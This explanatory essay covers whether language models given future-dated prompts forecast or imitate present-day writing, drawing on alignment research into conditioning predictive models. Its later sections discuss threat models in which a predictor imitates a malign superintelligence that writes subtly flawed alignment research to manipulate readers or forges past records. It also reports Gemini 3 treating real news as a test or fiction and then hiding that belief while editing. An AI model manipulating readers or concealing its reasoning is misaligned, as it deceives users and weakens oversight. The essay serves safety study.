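# Predicting the present versus the future: a predictor's uncertainty about its own date

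## Why a predictor's date matters

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers build it mainly by pre-training, in which they collect a very large body of writing, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjust the program's internal numbers until it gives high probability to each token based on the tokens before it. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the technical description of a family of openly available models, reports typical figures of trillions of tokens and a "knowledge cutoff" of June 2024. Nothing from after the cutoff went into pre-training, but people keep using such models long afterwards, and they can put any date into a prompt, the text they give the model to continue.

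If a prompt is dated 2050, a language model may predict what people will write in 2050, or it may produce what someone today would write under that date. Only the first is a forecast, though the two outputs can look much alike. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues raised this question in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) because they hoped to obtain future research from language models, and they supplied most of the terms used to discuss it.

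### The camera and the prompt

Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictive model, or predictor, which uses some picture of the world to predict what will be observed next. They draw on a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and others on "eliciting latent knowledge", in which a predictor forecasts the footage from security cameras in a vault holding a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and props a screen in front of the camera, the footage looks just as it would with the diamond in place, so the owner cannot tell from a correct prediction of the footage whether the diamond is still there.

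For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write text, some of it reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and split it into tokens. The hidden states are the facts about the world that led people to write as they did. A good predictor needs at least a rough model of both, because the same event produces different training data depending on who writes about it and which pages the developers keep.

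A prompt then works as a conditional, an observation that the model takes as given before it predicts. Write $x$ for the prompt, $w$ for a possible state of the world and $y$ for the continuation. An ideal predictor would compute

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_w P(y \mid w, x)\,P(w \mid x), \qquad P(w \mid x) \propto P(x \mid w)\,P(w).$$

The second expression gives more weight to worlds in which somebody would plausibly have written the prompt and the camera would have picked it up. The continuation comes from those worlds. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before an asteroid hits the Earth. A powerful model would have to account for changes in society between now and the impact, and for how early the last broadcast must go out if communications fail.

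This kind of inference also works backwards in time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if we know we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it was very probably there yesterday. Causes still run forward, and only our beliefs about yesterday have changed. Similarly, a text that really came from 2050 would carry information about the 2030s and 2040s, and a model that took it as genuine would have to make its predictions about those decades consistent with the text.

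What a model infers depends on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that observes Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information might infer that he moved for family reasons. A model with the information that he grew up there might infer that an earthquake was the better explanation. This account is idealized. In the discussion under the forum version of the paper, one of the researchers called the network of hidden states and the backward inference "conceptual handles", and did not expect a real model to contain either one literally.

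A user can condition the model only on observations, never directly on facts. This limit on conditionals matters a great deal for dates, because anybody can type "12 March 2050" at the top of a page written in another year. In the formula, the printed date is part of $x$. The model has to infer when the page was actually written, which is part of $w$.

### Three dates

It helps to distinguish three dates. The document date is the day somebody wrote a text. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the model's training data. The date of use is the day somebody runs the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, have a training cutoff of June 2024, but a blog post in their training data might have a document date of 2009. OpenAI's sample instructions for running these models list the current date, 28 June 2025, on a separate line below the cutoff.

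The gap between a model's cutoff and its use causes errors in practice. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, which had a reliable cutoff of January 2026 but was still about three months behind when it came out in April 2026. In a developer-forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, OpenAI explained that it adds a sentence giving the cutoff to the instructions for GPT-4o mini because the model otherwise "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge".

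A language model can be unsure of the date because its training text doesn't arrive in chronological order. When a predictor learns from video frames in the order a camera took them, the latest frame is always the present and the next is always in the future, so every training step is a small forecast. A language model instead learns to predict words in reading order. The last word of a news story from 1998 is not a later event than the first, and the model may be trained on that story after one from 2022. Hubinger and colleagues write that the time of collection "simply becomes a hidden variable that the model has to estimate". The name of a president or the price of a phone will often reveal the year, and a model that guesses the year well will predict the next word better.

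The cutoff is harder to infer, because no document is marked as the last. Hubinger and colleagues presume that a model must be at least somewhat uncertain about when its data collection stopped. For instance, developers may pre-train a model on text up to 2021 and then fine-tune it (train it further, usually on a smaller set) on text from 2022. The fine-tuning text is then from the future relative to the pre-training data.

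Researchers who measure cutoffs from outside also find them blurred. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated an "effective cutoff" for each source in a model's training data and found that it often differs drastically from the date the developer reports. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers abruptly got worse. For xAI's Grok-4 the drop came in late 2024, close to the declared cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked. For the larger gpt-oss model the drop came in September 2023, but the model gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because Anthropic trained it in stages.

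These figures call for some caution because refusing to answer lowers a model's score as much as missing knowledge does. Claude Sonnet 4 refused nearly half the questions about the period between its two drops. Still, a model's stated cutoff is plainly a poor guide to the text it was trained on.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) directly tested what a model treats as "now". They gave 13 pre-trained models the opening "In [year] there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the past tense was less likely fell, on average, about ten months from the training cutoff, so pre-training does give models some information about when their data end.

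Asking directly for the current year gave different results. After pre-training on data that ran to 2023, the model OLMo2-7B named years that averaged 2016 and varied with the wording of the request. It settled on 2023 only after fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers. The researchers then wrote a different current year into the models' standing instructions. The models' stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases, but their verb tense did so in only 1.7%. A model can thus state the current date correctly while still using verb tenses that fit its training cutoff. Verb tense is a narrow test of where a model's past ends, and it doesn't show how the model would handle a page from well beyond that point.

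### The plan to obtain future research

Interest in this question came from people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a safe use for very capable predictors, and their main example was predicting the alignment research that humans would write. Faithfully predicting today's writing has an obvious drawback for this purpose. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it produced a bland essay saying that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what such a document would say if written now. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the output at least read as though it offered a solution.

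They concluded that one should condition on situations in which the research would be better, and the future is an attractive candidate. If a model could predict what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050, a website where researchers in the field publish, its users could have decades of insights early.

The idea was at least half a year old by then. Jose credits it to a writer known as Janus, and *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) describes an extravagant version. Jermyn's prompt describes a world that bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000 and spends 2% of its GDP on alignment. It keeps this up until the year 4000, when researchers produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work. The model's task is to write out that textbook.

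That plan needs a model that can change past events and work out the consequences. Jermyn dropped this requirement in a July 2022 follow-up, worried that a model would keep reproducing what it had seen in training. Given a past without the industrial revolution, for example, it might predict that industrialization happened some other way, because aircraft appear throughout its training data. Jermyn therefore assumed that the model generalizes to futures consistent with its training data but not to altered pasts, and allowed only conditionals about the time after the data end.

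The simplest proposal under this rule was to ask the model for the contents of the Alignment Forum five years ahead. Users could also condition on researchers spending more time on the problems that seemed most important, or prompt for a 2027 note titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". Five years was a compromise, since a more distant future is more likely to contain dangerous AI systems whose writing the model would imitate.

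Jermyn's assumption about futures is stronger than it looks. The model in the follow-up learns to predict later observations from earlier ones, as in the video case, so predicting a page from five years ahead is a familiar task over a longer span. Ordinary text pre-training doesn't give a model this practice. Six months later, Hubinger and colleagues, including Jermyn, treated generalization to the future as an open question.

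### What a prompt dated 2050 could mean

A real forecast predicts what will be observed after the model's training cutoff by projecting the world forward to the date in question. Even a question about last month can require a forecast if the model's data ended the month before that. If a prompt consists of the Alignment Forum's page header, a title, an author's name and a date in 2050, forecasting the post means estimating which research programmes survived, what the field learned from the AI systems of the 2030s and 2040s, who is still writing, and whether the forum still exists. The post would then mention developments that no reader today has heard of and treat some matters now in dispute as settled. Many of the details would be wrong, as in any forecast over such a distance, but they would be the model's best estimate of that year.

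A counterfactual present is a version of today's world, altered as little as needed to contain the prompt. "Today" has to mean the latest world that the model's data describe. If the prompt is an Alignment Forum page dated 2050, the smallest change might be that somebody wrote fiction or an April Fools' post, or mistyped the year. The continuation is then what that present-day author would write, with current ideas and names and some invented history to go with the date. Asking for a better post selects for a better present-day author or a stranger version of the present, but it does not bring in any research from after the cutoff.

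A third reading applies when the prompt implies a counterfactual past, which is a version of an earlier period that contradicts the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model with data up to 2022 and a prompt that mentions a nuclear war in 2020. If the 2050 post mentioned that war, the model would have to add the war to 2020 and then predict how the altered world would develop over the next thirty years. Jermyn's textbook also implies a counterfactual past, because it includes a ban in the year 2000. The plain 2050 header doesn't, since it contradicts nothing before the cutoff.

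Training does not determine which of these a model will produce. Every document in the training data was written before the cutoff, even if it has a later date printed on it. A model that would forecast 2050 and a model that would imitate a present-day author can therefore make the same predictions on all of those documents and finish training with the same score. Their predictions differ only on a prompt like this one, where the printed date is later than the period in which the training data was collected. The answer then depends on whether somebody wrote the page before the cutoff or data is still being collected in 2050, and nothing in the training data shows when collection stops.

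## Reasons to expect a forecast or a counterfactual present

The main reason to expect a counterfactual present is that every training document predates the cutoff, even if it carries a later date. A prompt dated 2050 looks like science fiction or a planning scenario, so the model should continue it as present-day writing.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a page containing a full solution to the alignment problem. Such a page would be very surprising today and perhaps less so in 2050. But the model can only treat the page as coming from 2050 if it assigns some probability to its training data including pages from then. It might assign a higher probability to someone having already solved the problem.

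### How far the premises hold

For the argument to hold, the training data must have a cutoff, the model must have learned that cutoff from the data, and it must apply the same cutoff to whatever text it predicts next.

Hubinger and colleagues give some reasons to doubt this. Pre-training data come from many different dates, so the model shouldn't treat it as implausible that somebody will add later documents. If the data run from 1995 to 2025, the model may treat 2026 as the next year in the series. A model that counts fine-tuning data as part of its camera would also have good reason to expect pages from after the end of pre-training.

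These replies work much better for 2026 than for 2050. Fine-tuning text is usually newer than pre-training text by months or a few years. For the camera to record a page from 2050, somebody must still be training the same model then, or "the camera" must mean something broader, like the general practice of collecting text from the web. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether a model would count a future website that future developers would collect.

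A model's uncertainty about when its training data ends matters for pages dated close to the cutoff, but makes little difference for a page dated 25 years later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its developer's stated cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues found three drops in knowledge for Mixtral-8x22B.

The other premise is that text dated after the training cutoff was written before the cutoff. This is true of every such page in the training data, but the data also support the competing pattern that printed dates are usually right. A news story dated March 2019 nearly always comes from March 2019. The two patterns conflict only for pages dated after the cutoff. The model may have little reason to doubt a date one month after the cutoff, but almost everything it has seen dated 2050 is fiction or speculation.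 So a model could make a real forecast of next month's news and still continue a page dated 2050 as a present-day author would.

### A worked example

The argument depends on comparing two probabilities, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a model predicts that, of the documents its camera records, 1 in 10 million is authentically from 2050 and 1 in 100,000 was written in the present but dated 2050. The model predicts some authentic 2050 documents even though its training data contains none.

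Now suppose the prompt opens soberly, like an ordinary technical post. Half of the authentic documents would open this way, but only one in twenty of the present-day ones, since most of those are stories or jokes. Write $F$ for an authentic page from 2050, $C$ for present-day writing under that date, and $x$ for the prompt's opening. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(F \mid x)}{P(C \mid x)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(x \mid F)}{P(x \mid C)} = \frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-5}} \times \frac{0.5}{0.05} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

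Odds of 1 to 10 give the forecast a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If a user ran the prompt eleven times on an ideal predictor, about one continuation would be a real forecast, and the others would be what a sober present-day author would write under a 2050 date.

A better prompt can change this. A second, independent clue that is also ten times as common in authentic pages would bring the odds to even, and a third would raise the forecast to about 91%. Such clues are hard to find because a present-day author can imitate a sober tone, an academic format or a list of invented references, and a clue that is equally common in both kinds of page doesn't change the odds.

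The starting share matters just as much. If the model expected 1 document in a million to be authentic, the sober opening alone would make the odds even. If it expected none, the odds would stay at zero whatever the prompt contained. Hubinger and colleagues describe this situation when they warn that a model might learn a camera with a strict time bound. Such a model could know a lot about how the world is likely to develop and still never use that knowledge to continue a page dated 2050.

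### Physical cameras and general inductors

Whether the first number is zero depends on what the model has learned about its data source. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. A model with a physical camera represents its source as a specific process that collects data in the real world. Some details of that process may be uncertain, but the model's hypotheses include only physical processes of that kind. A general inductor keeps many hypotheses about what produces its data, potentially every process that a computer could carry out, and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that predicted the data well. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no computer can run in full, works this way.

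A physical camera may or may not have an end date. One of the paper's examples is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", which rules out a page dated 2050. But the paper also describes a model that predicts what its cameras will see in the future, as long as they exist. That model could forecast the 2050 page if it predicted that data collection would still be running. Both cameras are physical, so knowing that a model has a physical camera isn't enough to predict how it will respond to a future date.

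A general inductor would normally include some hypotheses under which collection continues, so it would give an authentic 2050 page a small but nonzero probability. The size of that probability depends on which hypotheses remain plausible after training. For example, a page from before 2025 is twice as probable if the source draws pages evenly from 2000 to 2025 as it is if the source draws them evenly from 2000 to 2050. Twenty such pages favor the first hypothesis by a factor of about a million, so training would quickly rule out the idea that pages from 2050 are already mixed into the data.

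It would not eliminate a source that works in batches, with everything up to 2025 in the first batch and newer text in later ones, because that source predicts the first batch exactly as well as one that stops in 2025. The replies about extended collections and fine-tuning rely on the possibility of a later batch. The weight the model gives that possibility has to come from its prior assumptions or from what it has read about how developers work, and a language model may have read quite a lot about that.

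Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a general inductor is the simplest way for a model to represent its camera, because a physical camera needs extra built-in information about what counts as one. They still want the physical kind for safety, since a general inductor would also give weight to the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation. A user who wants forecasts therefore needs a physical camera that is also open-ended, which is a stricter requirement than either property alone. They don't think theory can settle which kind a real model has, so researchers would need interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations.

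### The 2023 tests

Without such tools, Hubinger and colleagues looked at how the models of the time behaved, and their best guess was that these models mostly simulated counterfactual presents. GPT-3.5 seemed to write from the standpoint of a person today even when they explicitly instructed it otherwise. For example, it tended to use "today" to mean the actual present rather than the future date in question.

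They also showed excerpts from newspaper articles to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, and asked it to judge whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 even though it had accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date, and even when nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year. It seems to have been somewhat sensitive to when its training data ended, but the results were erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100.

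GPT-3.5 also missed clues that most readers would catch. It accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections when the date was in an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds no midterms, and an article about snow in New York when the date was in July. If a model doesn't check a date against the season, its judgment of a page dated 2050 probably isn't based on a careful estimate of where the page came from. The researchers only "weakly" believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. After these investigations, they removed an example from an earlier draft in which a future date seemed to draw a better attempt at the alignment problem out of the model, because the effect wasn't clearly real.

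Even consistent results would not have shown whether the model was forecasting or writing a counterfactual present. Somebody who asks whether an article is authentic already has the article, so "no" is the right answer for a page dated 2050, however well the model can forecast. The use of "today" is more direct evidence because it appears in the continuation itself. But a model that forecasts badly will also use present-day language and ideas, so its output could look just like a counterfactual present.

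OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so its answers may reflect that training more than anything it learned in pre-training. Testing a model that has only been pre-trained would avoid this problem, but the original davinci model tended to produce repetition and memorized text when Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their alignment prompts on it with the randomness in its output turned off.

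### Chat models that reject real news

More recent chat models provide a different kind of evidence, because users now routinely show them genuine reports from only a year or two after their training cutoff.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is the best-known example. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, includes an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access and could not convince the model that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images, it said they were AI-generated fakes and cited small details in the thumbnails of image search results as evidence. Karpathy later noticed that the search tool was off. Once he turned it on, the model found the news itself and accepted the date. Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with out-of-date standing instructions, so the exchange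 may not be typical.

The same review reports a case where the standing instructions gave the current date, 18 November 2025. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit some of it. In its reasoning, which Google shows to users in lightly summarized form, the model treated this date as in the future and the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It also doubted that GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, was a real model. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

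The behavior persisted for months. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a February blog post, collects examples from Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning on ordinary questions. Asked who leads the Department of War, the model described news reports from 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the vice president, it concluded that its search results were probably simulated and that it was being tested. Asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered a wrong system clock, a request for predictions, a fictional setting and "a future model with future data". It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

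The model considered much the same explanations that the argument about future dates compares: present-day fiction, a counterfactual scenario and real data from a later date. It often preferred the wrong one, even when given strong evidence. If a chat model can mistake real news from a year or two past its cutoff for satire, it seems unlikely to believe a typed date of 2050. Karpathy's case also suggests that the model gave the later date a low starting probability rather than zero, because news it found through its own search tool convinced it after the same kind of evidence from a user had failed.

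This behavior has other possible explanations, however. Blair guessed that Google had trained Gemini so heavily on evaluations that it came to treat almost anything as a test. In that case the suspicion would come from fine-tuning and have little to do with how the model represents its camera. The model's written reasoning also may not describe the computation that led to the answer. In the newsletter case, the belief that the events were fictional made no visible difference to the edits.

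Sometimes the problem lies outside the model. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT denied that it had happened, and Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". *Wired* attributed these answers to training cutoffs. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this explanation. When researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so they concluded that the system was inconsistent about when to search. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power to answer it.

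How often a model refuses also depends heavily on its developer. For events after the point where a model's knowledge dropped, Pęzik and colleagues found refusal rates from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3-4B to 99% for its Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they attribute the variation to training after pre-training. Neither rate shows whether the underlying model could forecast the events.

### Whether the models are predictors at all

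The reasoning about cameras assumes that a language model has some picture of the world and infers where a page came from, which may not be true. Hubinger and colleagues list other things a language model could be, including a loose collection of heuristics and a model of which tokens tend to follow which. For a model like that, there would be no real answer to whether it was predicting a forecast or a counterfactual present. A date of 2050 would make the vocabulary of futuristic writing more likely. The output would resemble a counterfactual present, but the model would not have compared explanations to produce it.

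They reply that such alternatives stop being plausible as models become more capable. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a program that predicts their writing well must represent much of the world around them. They expect it to represent an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, because extra detail brings diminishing returns. This is a good argument that capable models contain a substantial picture of the world, but it gives less support to the idea that they carefully infer when somebody wrote a page, which is the step that matters here. In 2023 text-davinci-002 was plainly bad at that step, although models have become far more capable since.

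Fine-tuning, which nearly every model in use has undergone, raises a further doubt about whether a model is a predictor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce outputs that score well. The trained model may still be a predictor that always conditions on something like "a helpful assistant is answering". Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. Training may instead turn the model into an agent that pursues high ratings or some other goal. This could happen if training repurposed the machinery the model had used to predict people who plan, or if a simple goal took less information to encode than the full description of a helpful assistant.

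The best support for the hypothesis comes from a 2022 result by Korbak and others. Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the pre-trained model. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the pre-trained model gives to a continuation $y$, $r(x,y)$ is the rating and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal end point of training is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

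This has the form of a Bayesian update, with the pre-trained model as the starting belief and the rating as the evidence. If raters scored forecasts and counterfactual presents equally, the proportions of the two would not change, and the figure in the worked example would stay at 9%. But raters may well prefer one to the other. Many chat models also go through training that rewards them for stating their cutoff or declining to speculate, which would move the proportions further from where pre-training left them.

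Real training may stop short of this end point, and Hubinger and colleagues say only that the hypothesis would hold if the theory carried over to practice. Even if it did, a developer could not easily tell which conditional the training had built in, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can get the same ratings. Similarly, a model that answers as an assistant living in 2025 and one that answers as an assistant with no fixed date could score equally well on questions asked in 2025, then respond quite differently to a page from 2050.

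## What is simulated under each reading

Suppose a user gives a capable predictor the title "A full solution to the alignment problem" and asks for the rest of the page. The result depends on who could have written such a page in the world the predictor is predicting.

In a counterfactual present, almost nobody could have written a real solution to alignment, so the model will probably produce a story, a parody or a paper that only discusses what a solution would involve. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' Day post just as well as a serious prompt. This reading also limits the model's usefulness, because even a model capable of better research than anyone alive would not produce that research when predicting a world where nobody could plausibly have written it.

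Users can make a joke a less likely explanation for the textbook by showing the model the same textbook on several days, none of them 1 April, along with technical reviews, news coverage and cryptographically signed endorsements from researchers. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to solve the problem of fiction in the long run. But no such textbook has appeared, so each added observation also makes the full set of observations less probable, which creates a more serious problem.

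A real forecast can draw on decades of imagined research, to the extent that the model can work out that research itself. The forecast also includes the AI systems the model expects by then, some of which will be writing papers. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would probably have been exceptional people, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been machines. Similarly, asking for better research, or for research from a later date, makes an AI author more likely.

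A counterfactual past, such as the one in Jermyn's imagined textbook, could in principle provide a long period of research without AI authors, if the model predicts as though the altered history were real.

### Why a perfect solution might come from a malign AI

An AI author could be harmless, but the model might instead predict a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that would write text to manipulate its readers. Such an AI could publish alignment research that looks excellent but contains a subtle flaw. If the model output this research and people in the real world used it, they might build the AI that its author wanted.

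*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests two reasons an AI might fake a thousand years of human research. It might suspect that it was inside a prediction, or want influence in worlds where it did not exist. Once it controlled its own world, faking the research would take few of its resources.

The predictor does not have to be malign or superintelligent to imitate an AI that is both. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher would be unwise, even though the imitation would be imperfect. A model can also infer that such an AI might exist without having seen text from one in its training data.

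The question is when the model would choose this explanation. Write $E$ for the observation of a convincing solution, $H$ for the case where people produce it with no malign superintelligence around, and $M$ for the case where a malign superintelligence exists. Assume that $E$ has no other explanation and that the AI would produce $E$ for certain. Then

$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{P(M)}{P(M) + P(H)}.$$

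With made-up numbers, the three readings compare as follows.

| World | Chance that people produce the solution | Chance of a malign superintelligence | Chance that it wrote the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 99% |
| 2050 | 0.1 | 0.2 | about 67% |
| A past before capable AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 0.1% |

A hidden malign AI is improbable today, but a sudden human solution is a hundred times less probable, so the AI is the more likely explanation. The 2050 forecast is somewhat safer because malign AI is 2,000 times as likely in that year as today, while a human solution is 100,000 times as likely. Both outputs would still be far too dangerous to read.

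The order reverses for a modest request, and the counterfactual present is much safer. Suppose the user wants a competent post on a familiar problem, and people would write one with probability 0.5 in either year. The chance of a malign author is then about 0.02% today and 29% in 2050. The forecast has an advantage only when the request is very unlikely to be met today.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, if an observation is less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence, users should expect the output to come from that superintelligence. The relevant probability is the model's own, which users may misjudge. The model might assign a fairly high probability to a malign AI simply because it is uncertain what other laboratories have built. Users who want a forecast can first ask the model how likely various events are, but Hubinger and colleagues expect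 this to be much harder for counterfactual presents.

### Objections to the calculation

The 99% figure for today depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would be certain to produce the observation. A comment under *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* notes that the AI might have to guess what users will ask for. If it had only a 1 in 100 chance of arranging the right observation, the figure would fall to 50%.

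The commenter suggested choosing the condition at random to make it harder to guess, but a reply shows why this may not help. Suppose the user picks one of four mutually exclusive events, each with a natural probability of 1/8. An AI that knows the list has a 1/4 chance of guessing the right event, so observing that event doubles the odds of manipulation. The user could instead condition on any of the four happening, without specifying which. That has a natural probability of 1/2, and the AI could make it certain, so the odds would also double and randomizing gains nothing here.

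The human explanation may also deserve more weight. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that a model shown unusually good research might infer that the whole field is already more advanced. Suppose the model gives such worlds a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a tenth of them contain a solution. The chance of a human solution is then at least 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a malign author falls to about half. This would limit how strange the model's explanations become, though nobody has measured what probability a real model would give such worlds.

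If the predictor is forecasting, users can try to choose conditions that make future AI less likely. Jermyn's July 2022 follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, proposes conditioning on a United States ban on exporting chip designs, which would set chip production back by a few years. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories, or on a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive.

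Suppose such a setback has a probability of 1 in 100 and prevents any new malign AI before 2050, while people still have a 0.1 chance of solving alignment. The human explanation then has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The remaining danger, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, is a malign AI that already exists and could have faked the setback too. The chance of a malign author therefore falls from 67% to about 9%. No condition on the future can remove this remaining risk, because the AI would already exist.

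Jermyn also warns against asking a model for five years of research, telling it that this research exists today, and then asking for five more years. The research was plausible as a forecast, but it is very improbable as a description of the present, because five years of work would have had to appear overnight. Jermyn thinks this "almost guarantees" that the model will infer that a powerful AI was involved.

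Some researchers doubt that this approach is practical. In a discussion under *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) by Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, one critic objected that it would require waiting for much larger models. The critic argued that developers could get the same useful work sooner by training a smaller, less dangerous model in the ordinary way. A defender mostly agreed about current models but expected the larger ones to arrive anyway, along with the risks from their predictions.

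In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger separates two of these risks. Hubinger argues that training purely on prediction has continued to produce predictors rather than agents, and lowers the estimated chance that pre-training alone leads to catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%. But a predictor can still imitate something dangerous. Reinforcement learning might favor an AI character based on the model's guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model imitates such a character badly, so characters drawn from fiction do better in training, but this advantage could disappear as the predictor improves. If Hubinger is right, a developer could end up with a malign character without anybody writing an improbable prompt.

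Hubinger and colleagues are "generally agnostic" about whether predicting the present or the future is better, for both usefulness and safety. The calculation supports their caution, because the answer changes with the request and with probabilities that nobody knows how to measure in a real model.

### Predicting the past

The last row of the table suggests a different approach. If malign superintelligence was very unlikely in some earlier period, users could ask for research from that period and avoid most of the risk. Hubinger and colleagues discuss two ways to do this, which place very different demands on the model.

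Developers could train a model only on old data and ask it about the period between the end of that data and the present. A model with data up to 2015 might predict what researchers would have written in 2020 if they had started on alignment earlier. Nothing in its training data contradicts the request, and its estimate of how likely malign AI is reflects what people could have known in 2015.

Users could benefit from hindsight. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests taking a research plan that now looks obviously right and asking what would have happened if people had adopted it years ago. But developers must give up recent data. If they use only text from before the internet, Jermyn notes, they probably won't have enough to train a useful model. Users can also ask only about changes that come after the training data ends.

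The other method keeps all the training data and prompts the finished model with an altered past. In the earlier example of a 2020 nuclear war and a model with data up to 2022, the training data includes two years of news from a world without that war, so the prompt is almost certainly not a true report. The model might still predict an alternative history in which researchers carried on after the war. It might instead continue the page as fiction, or predict text from a world where a deceptive superintelligence has manipulated the past.

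That last possibility undermines the safety advantage. An AI that existed in 2022 could have forged documents dated 2020, so the relevant probability is the model's estimate for 2022 or later, not 1 in a billion. Putting an early date on the prompt therefore does not make the model judge the world as of that date. Hudson concedes that a model good at predicting the real world may need extra training before it can predict alternative pasts.

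If a fully trained model handled altered pasts well, this method would be far more powerful, because users could stop the development of AI early in the imagined history and then ask for the results of many decades of human research. Hubinger and colleagues call the method "very promising" on that condition, but warn of considerable danger if users don't understand how the model interprets the request.

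### Predictions that make themselves true

Even without malign authors, a published prediction can change the outcome it describes, and predicting the past could help with this problem too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that predicts share prices for investors who act on its answers. Investors sell if it predicts a fall and may buy if it predicts a rise, which moves the price in the predicted direction, so either prediction could turn out right.

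A prediction of this kind is self-consistent when the event has the stated probability once people have read the answer. For an event $B$ and a published probability $p$, this means

$$P(B \mid \text{answer} = p) = p.$$

Several values of $p$ may satisfy the equation, and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the one people would like best. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which prophecy to fulfill. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model would favor stable, easily predicted worlds, and point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. People would resist a prediction that looked terrible, but their resistance only favors predictions that look good to them.

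The basic effect does not require advanced AI. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeated a choice task for five rounds and saw an AI's prediction after each round. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behavior. This is a small effect in a simple task, and it doesn't show that a model would learn to seek such effects.

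One remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) tests this with a simulated predictor of company profits. The designers train the predictor only on cases where they hide its answer from everyone. When investors do see a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would earn 100 if nobody saw a prediction. The predictor's answer is then 100, but if investors see it, the company earns 130. A prediction that investors see comes true only if it is 175, because 70 plus 60% of 175 is 175.

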